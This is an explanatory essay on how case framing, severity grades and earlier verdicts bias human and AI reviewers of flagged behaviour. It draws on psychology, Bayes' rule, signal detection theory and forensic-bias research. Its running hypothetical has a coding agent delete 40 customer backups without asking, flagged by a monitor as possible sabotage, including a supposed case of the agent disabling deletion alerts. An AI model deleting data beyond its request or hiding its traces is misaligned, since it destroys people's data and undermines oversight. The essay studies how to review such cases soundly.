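# How Case Framing and Referral Context Sway Human and AI Reviewers of Flagged Behavior

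## What a reviewer of flagged behavior is shown

Reviewers of flagged behavior decide whether an action that a person or automated system has identified as suspicious was a violation. Content moderators, fraud investigators, disciplinary panels and forensic examiners have long done this kind of work. Reviewers now also judge the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. In all these settings, the evidence usually comes with a label, a note from whoever referred the case, and sometimes a colleague's verdict. These additions can change a reviewer's judgment even when the evidence is the same. Psychologists have studied such effects in people for more than fifty years, and computer scientists now study them in language models.

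A flag here means that a person or an automated system has marked an action as a possible violation that needs review. Referral context is everything a reviewer learns about a case besides the evidence. When an AI agent is under review, the main evidence is the transcript, which records the agent's instructions, writing and actions.

### A backup deletion, from monitor to appeal

Suppose a company's storage server is nearly full, and an engineer tells a coding agent to clear out whatever nobody needs. The agent finds 70 weekly backups of a customer database, deletes the 40 oldest without asking, and reports that it has freed the space by removing old archives. The engineer's instruction did not mention backups, and nothing in the transcript shows whether anyone still wanted the old ones. The record fits ordinary tidying or carelessness, but it also fits sabotage, since someone who wanted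 to make damage permanent would delete backups too.

The first reader is a monitor, an automated system (often itself a language model) that reads an agent's activity and flags some of it. This one marks the deletion "possible sabotage", severity 3 out of 4. The label implies a motive, whereas "unrequested deletion" would have described the same command without one. The 3 could measure how much harm such a deletion might do, how sure the monitor is that something is wrong, or a blend of both, and the people who see it later will often not know which.

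Monitors can flag far more cases than people have time to read, so a second language model filters out those it judges to be false alarms. This filter is an AI judge, a language model asked to give a verdict or score on a piece of work or behavior. It receives the transcript with the monitor's label attached and returns "likely violation, escalate", and this verdict stays with the case. Because the filter saw the label when it read the transcript, its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent second opinion, but to later reviewers it looks as though two systems reached the same view separately.

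*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) describes this as the usual situation for an AI judge, whose prompt tends to include a human reviewer's note, a label from a cheaper first screening, or a rubric written with a particular failure in mind. Context can also build up unintentionally. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) points out that a score from one round of review can remain in the text the model receives in the next.

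Transcripts of long tasks are tedious to read, so the human reviewer starts from a summary written by the filter or a triage analyst. An accurate summary of one incident could read "The agent destroyed 40 customer-database backups without authorization" or "During a requested cleanup, the agent removed the 40 oldest of 70 backups". The first uses a harsher verb and omits the cleanup request and the 30 surviving backups. The choice of summary can therefore change the evidence as well as its wording, at least for a reviewer who never opens the transcript. The reviewer also sees a referral note above the summary, such as "Security wants this looked at urgently. Second deletion this month." This note shows who is worried and how much, and mentions another incident that may be unrelated.

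The reviewer then answers a question on a form. "Did the agent sabotage the backups?" suggests a single hypothesis, while "What did the agent do, and did it break any rule?" leaves room for others. The rest of the queue matters as well. A reviewer who has spent the morning on agents that copied passwords comes to the deletion with a different sense of what is normal than one who has just closed a run of harmless scripts. The case file does not record what the reviewer saw beforehand.

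Finally, the engineer's team appeals. The appeal reviewer sees all the material accumulated so far, the human reviewer's verdict and reasons, and a statement from people with an interest in clearing the agent. The task may also have changed. In many appeal procedures, the reviewer judges whether the earlier decision was reasonable, and a decision can pass that test more easily than it could survive a fresh review of what the agent did. Some deference to the earlier verdict is then part of the job, so not all of it should be counted as bias.

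The parts of this invented case have real counterparts. OpenAI's internal monitor grades its alerts by severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Anthropic has used its model Claude to review transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and users whose accounts Anthropic bans can appeal for a review. People and language models now both review flagged behavior, often one after the other on the same case.

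### Anchoring, framing and confirmation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value or verdict seen beforehand. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the standard demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

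An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished thinking. In the same article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. The median was 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people multiplying the first few terms and then adjusting too little. In the backup case, the possible anchors are the severity grade, the filter's verdict, and whatever the reviewer concludes from the first line of the summary before opening the transcript.

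A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are described. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain program. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain program, although the two problems are, in the article's words, "effectively identical". A case description can likewise present the same outcome to a reviewer as "kept 30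 of 70 backups" or "deleted 40 of 70 backups".

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or weighing evidence so that it supports what one already expects. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes this mostly unwitting habit from the work of a prosecutor, who knowingly builds a one-sided case. People test hypotheses in a lopsided way even when they do not care which answer is right.

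The human reviewer, looking for sabotage in the transcript, might notice that the agent never asked permission, that it chose backups when there were surely other large files on the server, and that its report called them "archives", which sounds evasive. All of this is consistent with sabotage, but nearly all of it is just as consistent with a hasty cleanup. Nickerson describes the mistake as considering how well an observation fits the favored hypothesis while neglecting how well it would fit if that hypothesis were false.

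Several of these effects can influence the same reviewer at once. A grade of 3 may pull the reviewer's own rating upward, the word "destroyed" may make the deletion seem worse, and the label may affect which lines of the transcript the reviewer rereads. The verdict alone seldom shows which of these effects influenced it.

### Why a label is more than a frame

Something clearly seems to have gone wrong in the disease problem, because the two descriptions are equivalent and the choices ought to match. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie call this principle description invariance, meaning that the same problem should get the same answer however someone describes it.

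Unlike a mere redescription of the deletion, the label "possible sabotage" shows that a monitor examined this activity and flagged it, which is not in the transcript. If the monitor seldom flags innocent cleanups, a reviewer who ignored the label would be discarding evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the monitor's hit rate (the share of real violations it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases it flags). A reviewer who leans toward condemnation after seeing the label is mistaken only if they lean further than the label warrants, or in the wrong direction.

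Even in classic framing problems, the choice of wording may convey relevant information. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) introduced information equivalence, a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two descriptions meet it only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Logically equivalent descriptions can fail this test. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry gives the example of a research team whose record can be stated as a success rate or a failure rate. Speakers tend to mention successes when the team impresses them, so a listener who thinks better of the team after hearing its success rate may be drawing a fair inference. Sher and McKenzie write that it is an open question how far the argument applies to choices like the disease problem.

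The argument applies to summaries. An analyst who writes "destroyed" where "removed" would do may have read the whole transcript and formed a view, in which case the verb reflects that reading. Or the analyst may have just reworded the monitor's label. The verb then adds no information, and a reviewer who treats the label and the summary as two separate reasons for suspicion has counted one signal twice. The reviewer cannot tell from the page alone which of these happened.

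### Holding the evidence fixed

Reviewers may condemn flagged cases more often than unflagged ones simply because the flagged cases are worse. To test whether context itself changes the verdict, experimenters in controlled studies hold the evidence fixed, change only the context, and compare the verdicts.

The design must separate evidence from context. The monitor's label is context, but the engineer's instruction to clear out the server is evidence, even though it came from outside the agent, because no one could judge the deletion without it. Forensic science has faced the same problem in deciding what a laboratory examiner should know about a criminal case. The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* takes the position that examiners should rely solely on information relevant to their task.

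With the line in place, an experimenter can give different reviewers the same transcript with different surroundings. Context that suggests a case is bad is a severity cue, and context that suggests it is fine is a leniency cue. For the backup deletion, each kind of context could point either way:

| Kind of context | As a severity cue | As a leniency cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Possible sabotage" | "Routine cleanup, picked for audit" |
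| Severity grade | 3 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Referral note | "Security wants this looked at urgently" | "Probably nothing, sending for completeness" |
| Earlier verdict | "Likely violation" | "No violation found" |
| Question wording | "Did the agent sabotage the backups?" | "Was this an acceptable cleanup?" |
| Other cases in the queue | Harmless scripts, against which the deletion stands out | Password thefts, against which it looks minor |

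The direction of the effect in the last row is a guess. A morning spent reviewing password thefts might equally make a reviewer more alert, so that the deletion looks worse. Finding out which happens requires an experiment.

A useful comparison is blind review, in which the reviewer does not see the flag, the earlier verdict or other referral context. Experimenters normally assign human reviewers at random to different versions of a case, because someone who has read one version remembers it when reading another. A language model can review the same transcript afresh many times, but its answers may vary from run to run, so a single changed verdict does not show that the context caused the change.

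Brown and colleagues handle that variation by repetition. Their judges are Agent-as-a-Judge systems, AI judges with tools of their own that can run code or query the database the agent worked on. Each judge assesses an agent's run three times without any cue, and the majority verdict becomes the baseline. It then assesses the same run three more times, and the only change to the material is an added one-sentence claim that an expert has already screened the run and reached the opposite conclusion. Three repetitions still leave some room for chance, mostly in cases where the judge was almost equally likely to give either verdict. In a related test of wording, they also use a placebo note of matching length, which helps to separate the effect of a claim from the effect of having more text to read.

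Kapetanovic and colleagues apply the same logic to scores. Their AI judges grade fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions: with no history, with a remark that the text is a revision, and with that remark plus an attempt number and a previous score. Unknown to the judge, the previous score is a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality. Comparing the third condition with the first measures the combined effect of the remark, the attempt number and the score, rather than the effect of the score alone.

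Comparing verdicts shows that context changed a reviewer's judgment, but the experimenter needs cases with a right answer to tell whether the change made the judgment more accurate. A flip is harmful if context turns a right verdict wrong, and helpful if it turns a wrong verdict right. Brown and colleagues can tell the two apart because automatic checks establish whether each task succeeded. They compute the harmful flip rate only over cases that the judge got right without the cue, which excludes errors the judge would have made anyway. The backup deletion has no such check. A test can confirm that 40 files are gone but not why the agent deleted them, so an experiment on that transcript could measure how far a label shifts the verdict without showing which verdict was correct.

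Both experiments also use cues that are worthless by design, one a false report and the other a random number, so reviewers have no good reason to be swayed by them. Labels in a working pipeline are usually somewhat informative. A judge that deferred to every cue would do terribly in such an experiment but might do rather well reviewing cases flagged by a monitor that is nearly always right.

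## When a flag should change the verdict

How much a reviewer should defer to a flag depends on how accurate the monitor is and how rare violations are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is a violation, and a monitor flags 90 percent of violations and 1 percent of innocent actions. Out of 100,000 actions, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 innocent actions. A flagged action therefore has about an 8 percent chance of being a violation (90 out of 1,089).

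Only 8 percent of flagged actions are violations, even though the monitor catches nine violations in ten, because innocent actions are so common that a 1 percent error rate among them produces far more flags than the violations do. A reviewer who took every flag as proof would therefore be wrong about eleven times in twelve. A flag is still strong evidence, since a flagged action is more than 80 times as likely to be a violation as an action picked at random.

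### Counting the flag once

Bayes' rule is the general method for this calculation, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a violation after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action was a violation than if it was innocent. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90 percent divided by 1 percent). The starting odds are 1 to 999, so the flag raises them to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which is again a probability of 8 percent. If the same monitor watched a group of agents in which 1 action in 10 was a violation, a flagged action would be a violation 91 percent of the time.

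Further evidence changes the odds in the same way. In the backup case, suppose the storage server keeps a log that the monitor never reads, and the log shows that the agent switched off deletion alerts before it started. If agents do this in 10 percent of sabotage cases and 2 percent of innocent cleanups, the log entry is five times as likely in a sabotage case. The odds of sabotage rise from 1:11 to about 5:11, a probability of 31 percent, so the deletion was still probably innocent. A log entry five times as likely in an innocent cleanup would have lowered the probability of sabotage to just under 2 percent.

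Multiplying like this is legitimate only if the new evidence is independent of the flag, both among real violations and among innocent actions. Within each group, flagged cases must be no more likely than unflagged ones to show the new evidence. The log entry could plausibly pass that test. But suppose the monitor flags any bulk deletion that nobody requested, and the reviewer opens the transcript, sees that the agent deleted 40 backups without asking, and feels that this confirms the suspicion. The unrequested deletion triggered the flag, so it is already included in the 8 percent, and the probability should not change. A reviewer who treated the flag and the deletion as separate clues of equal strength would multiply by 90 twice and arrive at 89 percent.

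This mistake, called double counting, is easy to make because rereading the suspicious passage feels like checking. Some checking does add information. If the monitor sometimes misreads transcripts, confirming that the deletion happened rules out one kind of false alarm and should raise the probability a little. The reviewer may also notice something the monitor could not take into account, such as a comment in the cleanup script explaining which backups the company must keep.

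### Sensitivity and the bar for condemning

Bayes' rule gives the belief a reviewer should hold. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how a label affects actual reviewers. The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of guilt. Violations give stronger impressions on average, but some innocent cases look worse than some real violations. The reviewer condemns every case whose impression is stronger than some threshold.

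Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average violation and the average innocent case, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when language models should act, gives the usual formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

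d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.84 for 80 percent and −0.84 for 20 percent. A reviewer with a c of zero leans toward neither verdict, and one with a negative c condemns more readily.

Suppose a reviewer judges two equivalent batches of 1,000 flagged cases, each containing about 83 violations. The monitor's label is hidden in the first batch, and "possible sabotage" appears at the top of each file in the second.

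| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 34% |
| d' | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 + 0.40 = 1.68 |
| c | 0 | −0.44 |
| Violations condemned, of 83 | 66 | 74 |
| Innocent cases condemned, of 917 | 183 | 316 |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 68% |

The label has lowered the amount of evidence the reviewer needs to condemn a case, without changing how well the reviewer can tell sabotage from cleanup. As a result, the reviewer catches about 8 more violations but also condemns about 130 more innocent cases.

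*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives several examples of disagreements that arose partly because people had different thresholds for a positive judgment. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists often classified the same X-ray differently. This was unexplained until researchers found that some radiologists called images abnormal more readily than others. Similarly, different definitions of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

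Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is independent of the reviewer's leaning only if both groups of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. This assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no verdicts; it requires graded ratings. A small change in d' between two conditions may therefore come from the shape of the curves rather than a change in the reviewer's ability.

### Accuracy and the cost of a miss

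Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, mixes the two measures. In the example it fell from 80 to 68 percent, as if the reviewer had become worse at the job. If half the cases had been violations, lowering the bar by the same amount would have left accuracy almost unchanged, at 78 percent. If 90 percent had been violations, accuracy would have risen to 88 percent. A reviewer who cleared all 1,000 flagged cases in the example without opening them would be right 92 percent of the time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar effect in real AI reviewers in *Beyond Accuracy*, where accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent with no loss of d'.

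A lower bar can still be the right choice, depending on how bad each kind of error is. In the example, it adds 132 false alarms and 8 hits, so it is worth using only if missing a violation is more than 16 times as bad as condemning an innocent case. If half the cases in the queue were violations, it would be worth using once a miss was about one and a half times as bad. How bad a false alarm is also depends on what condemnation leads to. Accepting 16 extra false alarms for each extra hit may be worthwhile if condemnation pauses the agent while an engineer spends five minutes on the file, but probably not if it closes a customer's account. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists eventually used both kinds of bar in turn, examining all the images with a low bar and then reexamining the positive ones with a high bar.

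*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) examines the same trade-off for fingerprint examiners. Thompson fitted a signal detection model to a large study of their accuracy and placed the modeled examiner in a simple imaginary court. The court convicts if an eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner is unsure, it convicts half the time. The eyewitness picks out 80 percent of guilty suspects and 30 percent of innocent ones. Thompson counts a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

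When only 10 percent of suspects are guilty, the court does best with the highest bar for conviction tested, scoring 85 overall, compared with 15 at the lowest. When 90 percent are guilty, it scores 15 at the highest bar and 49 at the lowest. A queue of flagged cases with an 8 percent guilt rate resembles the first situation, where a label that makes reviewers readier to condemn does the most harm.

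A total score can hide the risk to individuals, though. In Thompson's model, moving from the highest bar for conviction to the lowest raises an innocent suspect's risk of conviction from 0.6 to 8.1 percent, regardless of how many other suspects are guilty. Thompson discusses the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who holds that Western courts aim to keep this individual risk low even if the total score is worse. On that view, the guilt of most people in a queue is a poor reason to lower the bar for an innocent person in it.

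For a reviewer who aims for the best total, a flag should greatly reduce the evidence needed to condemn an action. If both errors are equally bad, someone checking randomly chosen actions should condemn only on evidence at least 999 times likelier under guilt than innocence, because innocent actions outnumber violations 999 to 1. Among flagged actions, evidence about 11 times likelier is enough. But a reviewer who knows that every case in the queue came from the monitor has presumably made this adjustment already, and seeing the label on each file is no reason to make it again. A detailed label might justify a further change if some labels are more reliable than others, but only as much as the difference in reliability warrants.

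People and machines may not adjust by the right amount. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent. For an ideal observer, this change multiplies the odds that a text is by an AI by 16. It mostly shifted the models' criterion (how readily they answered "AI") rather than their sensitivity (how well they told the two kinds of text apart). Before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, all six adjusted too little. After it, five of the six adjusted too much, with shifts in log-odds 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. The size of the overreaction varied with the wording. Laubrock treats the ideal as a reference point, not a rule that every sensible judge must follow.

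### Task-relevant and task-irrelevant information

Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether an examiner should know what else the police have found. The National Commission on Forensic Science addressed this question in its 2015 views document by distinguishing between task-relevant and task-irrelevant information. Thompson's article defines information as task-relevant if it changes the probability of the examiner's observations, assuming either that the suspect left the print or that someone else did. The fact that a print came from a curved surface is relevant because curvature distorts prints, but a suspect's confession is irrelevant because it doesn't affect how similar two prints from the same finger will look.

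Information that is irrelevant to an examiner's task can still be good evidence of guilt, as a confession usually is. Other context isn't evidence of anything in dispute. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who unconsciously lowers the threshold for a match after seeing photographs of mutilated murder victims.

In the backup case, the engineer's request to clear out the server is task-relevant for someone interpreting the transcript, because an innocent agent is much more likely to delete data if it has been told to free up space. The note that security is worried is irrelevant to that task. Whether the news of a "second deletion this month" is relevant depends on which agent made the first. If it was the same agent, the earlier incident might show how it normally carries out cleanups, which would help in interpreting this one. If it was a different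 agent, the news shows at most that deletions have been happening lately.

Some practitioners reject the restriction. They argue that a reviewer who considers everything will be right more often, and that it is odd to call context bias if it pushes someone toward the truth. They point out that a doctor would be foolish to diagnose a patient from a scan alone. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, replies that the examiner is more like the specialist who reads the scan for the doctor than the doctor who makes the diagnosis. He answers "a resounding no" to the question of whether such specialists do better with the full clinical picture, and cites a study in which clinical information greatly increased false alarms among experts reading heart ultrasounds.

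The medical evidence is more favorable to context than that. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a systematic review, found 16 studies of accuracy, and most of the results it describes are improvements. Three of the studies measured accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients. Readers with clinical information found more disease in all three, and in two they also cleared healthy patients more reliably. Simply being more willing to report disease could not produce both improvements, so the readers in those two studies had become better at telling the groups apart. In the third study, by Doubilet and Herman, detection rose from 38 to 84 percent with no improvement on healthy patients, which is much more ambiguous. Thompson cites work by the same pair to support his own answer.

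Another study, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, reports that three readers' accuracy in detecting primary tumors rose from 77 to 87 percent when they had the patient's history. That increase alone doesn't show that the history helped them distinguish patients with tumors from those without. Because 192 of the 252 readings were of patients who had a tumor, reporting tumors more readily would also have raised accuracy.

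Radiologists may benefit from a clinical history because much of it is task-relevant by the Commission's test. Knowing where the pain is helps them decide where to look, and knowing about an old operation changes what a healthy scan of that patient should look like. The radiology studies are therefore evidence against Thompson's sweeping answer about medicine, but not against the distinction between task-relevant and task-irrelevant information. Similarly, listing the files the company is legally required to keep in a referral note might help a reviewer interpret a transcript, but adding "Security wants this looked at urgently" would not.

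### Which stage combines the evidence

Thompson accepts that an examiner who uses all the available information may be right more often, but argues that doing so can make the court wrong more often, which he calls the criminalist's paradox. Suppose an examiner struggling with a smudged print learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and then reports a match. Confessions are mostly true, so the match is probably correct. But the jury also hears about the confession, takes the match for independent support, and so counts the confession twice. The match itself is also much weaker evidence if knowing about the confession makes the examiner more likely to report false matches. If the false match rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and nothing else changes, a match loses half its value as evidence. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, it loses 90 percent.

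Something like this happened to Josiah Sutton, a young Texan convicted of rape on two pieces of evidence. The victim identified him as her attacker, and a DNA analyst found that a mixed sample taken from her might include his DNA. The analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later testing ruled him out. In Thompson's account, each faulty piece of evidence had made the other seem stronger.

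Double counting can also lead a court to clear a guilty person. In *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) imagine a fingerprint analyst who finds a narrow match, then hears that a colleague's DNA test on the same weapon found no match. The analyst defers to the more reliable method and reports "no match", so the court has two results pointing to innocence. If the analyst had reported the match, the court would have seen a conflict and might have asked for more tests.

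Whether a reviewer should count the flag as evidence depends on their role, so each side of the argument is right about some reviewers. Whoever makes the final decision should use all the evidence, including the flag, but someone whose verdict feeds into that decision should report only what their own part of the evidence shows. The first-stage filter in the backup case has the second role. Suppose it performs like the reviewer in the table, with 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms when it can't see the monitor's label. Its verdict of "likely violation" then raises the probability of a violation from 8 to 26 percent. If seeing the label lowers its threshold, giving 90 percent hits and 34 percent false alarms, the same verdict raises the probability only to 19 percent. A lower threshold doesn't necessarily ruin the whole pipeline, because it also makes a clearance stronger evidence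 of innocence. But the human reviewer sees the same verdict either way and can't interpret it correctly without knowing which threshold the filter used.

The rule also covers people who check earlier work. When the Commission invited comments on a draft, the board of the American Society of Crime Lab Directors asked whether technical reviewers, who check an examiner's analysis, should also be kept from task-irrelevant information. The subcommittee replied that there was no reason for them to have it, but accepted that information needed to choose which examinations to do is task-relevant, at least at the start. By that reasoning, someone can direct the filter to the part of a long transcript where the deletion happened without mentioning that the monitor suspected sabotage.

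Gebharter and Sikorski support the principle behind the formal version of the test but show that its purely probabilistic wording fails to prevent double counting under some causal arrangements. A monitor's flag may be one such case. Features of the transcript trigger the flag, so learning that a case was flagged makes those features more probable, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. The formula would therefore class the flag as task-relevant, even though it was derived from the same transcript the reviewer is about to read. Telling whether a piece of context comes from outside the evidence or was derived from it requires knowing how the monitor works.

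How much a flag can add for a final reviewer depends partly on what the monitor saw. A monitor that saw only the transcript has no new facts to add, but it can help a reviewer who missed or misjudged part of the transcript, much as a colleague's reading would. A monitor that also had access to the agent's other sessions might have new facts. To weigh either flag properly, the final reviewer needs to know what the monitor examined, how often it is right about similar cases, and which earlier readers had already seen its label when they agreed with it.

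## Human reviewers told what to expect

Langer and Abelson (1974) showed clinicians a videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a new job. They told half of the clinicians that he was a job applicant and half that he was a patient. Behavior therapists described him as fairly well adjusted under either label, but clinicians of the more traditional psychoanalytic school found him more disturbed when they believed he was a patient.

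The patient label swayed the traditional clinicians but not the other group of professionals. The traditional clinicians may have had a reason to change their ratings, since being a patient is some evidence of being troubled. The experiment had no independent measure of how well adjusted the man was, so it can't show whose ratings were more accurate. It also used only one interview with one man.

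### Labels on pupils and patients

Schools in the United States refer children who seem to be struggling to a team that decides whether they need special education. In *The Influence of Test Scores and Naturally-Occurring Pupil Characteristics on Psychoeducational Decision*, Ysseldyke, Algozzine and colleagues (1979) gave 159 members of such teams a computer simulation of a referred child. They varied the child's sex, appearance and social background, and the problem named in the referral, across 16 conditions. In a 1981 article on simulated decisions, Algozzine and Ysseldyke considered the possibility that assessors will find a referred child eligible for special education even when the test results are normal.

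A referral could have that effect, since the assessors learn from it that a teacher has noticed a problem. Every child in the 1979 simulation came with a referral, though, so the study could compare kinds of referral but not a referred child with a child nobody had worried about. The 16 conditions also had only about ten assessors each, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. *Actions Speak Louder* (Fernald, Williams and Droescher, 1985) noted that earlier studies had found beneficial as well as harmful effects of diagnostic labels.

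In a later medical experiment, researchers randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two chart notes about the same hypothetical patient, one written in neutral language and the other in stigmatizing language. The patient was a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter*, trainees who read the stigmatizing note thought worse of the patient and treated his pain less aggressively, even if they recognized the language as stigmatizing.

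The two notes differed in the details they included as well as in tone. In the neutral one, the patient's girlfriend is by his side and will need to go home soon. In the other, she is lying on the bed with her shoes on and asks for a bus token. Some trainees may have drawn conclusions from the added details, just as a reviewer may from a summary that leaves out the cleanup request. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of wording and choice of details.

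### Fingerprint examiners and their own past verdicts

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) compared fingerprint examiners' judgments with the same examiners' earlier ones. They retrieved five pairs of prints from real investigations, each a mark from a crime scene and a suspect's print. In 2000, five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience had each declared one of these pairs a match. About five years later, a colleague gave each examiner the same pair again and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The examiners had agreed to be tested covertly some time in the next year, but did not know this was the test.

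The five examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background story. One again called the prints a match, one said there was too little information to decide, and three said the prints definitely did not match. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had independently confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, because the study had no comparison group that saw old prints again without the story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite later research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, four or more of five examiners would change their conclusions by chance in only about one in 2,000 such studies. This suggests that the story had an effect, but five examiners are far too few to show how often such an effect occurs.

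Examiners contradict themselves about 10 percent of the time even without a misleading story, so Dror and colleagues go too far when they argue that the result would remain striking in a sample ten times as large. They say that roughly 10 percent of the whole group would still have proved susceptible even if none of the additional examiners had changed their minds.

The story was also unusually strong. An examiner who believed it had excellent reason to think the prints came from different people, although the task was to report what the prints themselves showed. Dror and Charlton (2006) followed up with more ordinary context, giving six experienced examiners eight sets of prints each. Some of the files mentioned that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. A presentation published by the National Academies introduces this study as a response to people who find the first sample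 too small or the Madrid story too odd.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after receiving such information, 7 percentage points above the 10 percent baseline. The study had at most 48 judgments, so the excess is no more than three or four judgments. Ordinary context thus had a much smaller effect than the Madrid story, and this study alone can't rule out chance.

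The wider literature makes chance an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko (2019) of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, found 29 studies of cognitive bias in forensic science and judged two too flawed to use. Eleven studies gave practitioners or trainees information about the suspect or the crime, and it influenced their conclusions in nine. Counting positive results does not show how large the effects were, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. In *Assessing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019) warn that flawed methods and unrealistic conditions limit how far such findings apply to working laboratories.

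In their own recent experiment, Stewart and Kukucka asked members of the American public to compare a surveillance image of a robber with three faces that a facial recognition system had supposedly found. Randomly assigned labels described one man as having a record of similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third as a Coast Guard veteran. All three were presumably innocent. Of the 148 participants, 84 picked one of the three as the robber. Of those 84, 51 percent picked the man labeled as having a criminal record and 23 percent picked the veteran.

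Twenty-six percent of participants picked the second man, even though he was in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates. Only 14 percent passed the planned attention check, so most were not reading closely. Professional examiners would presumably take more care, but they also receive information about suspects' criminal histories. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that more than 40 percent of formal requests for forensic examination include whether the suspect has a criminal record.

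### The dispute over a child's death

*Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions* (Dror, Melinek and colleagues, 2021) reports a heavily disputed experiment on pathologists. The researchers sent a hypothetical case to 713 members of the National Association of Medical Examiners, and 133 replied. In the case, a three-year-old with a skull fracture, bleeding around the brain and bruises died soon after reaching the hospital. The caretaker described finding the child unresponsive on the living-room floor.

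Every pathologist received the same medical findings and ruled on the manner of death. Some were told that the child was Black and the caretaker was the mother's boyfriend, while the others were told that the child was white and the caretaker was the grandmother.

| Ruling | Black child, mother's boyfriend | White child, grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 23 | 9 |
| Accident | 4 | 19 |
| Undetermined | 38 | 40 |
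| All pathologists | 65 | 68 |

More than half of the pathologists in each group declined to choose between homicide and accident. The context had almost no effect on whether pathologists reached a conclusion, but it strongly affected which one they reached.

The same article compared death certificates from Nevada, where medical examiners over about ten years ruled 36 percent of unnatural deaths among Black children to be homicides, compared with 24 percent among white children. The article concedes that the true rates might differ, so these records can't show bias by themselves.

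The National Association of Medical Examiners demanded a retraction and complained to Dror's university, which dismissed the complaint. Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out ‘Emotional’ Response to Controversial Study* reports that the journal published 22 letters and that outside inquiries found no grounds for retraction. Some critics complained that the respondents might not all have been forensic pathologists. Others pointed out that the two versions differed in both race and caretaker, so the result could not demonstrate racial bias. The original article had already said this, and *Authors' Response to Peterson et al* (2021) repeated that the study tested the effect of irrelevant information in general.

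The most serious objection is that the caretaker's identity is relevant. Peterson and colleagues cited research showing that unrelated caretakers are much more likely than grandmothers to abuse a child. The authors called this an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about an individual from facts about a group. One of them, writing in For the Defense, a magazine for defense lawyers, compared it to inferring people's sex from their height.

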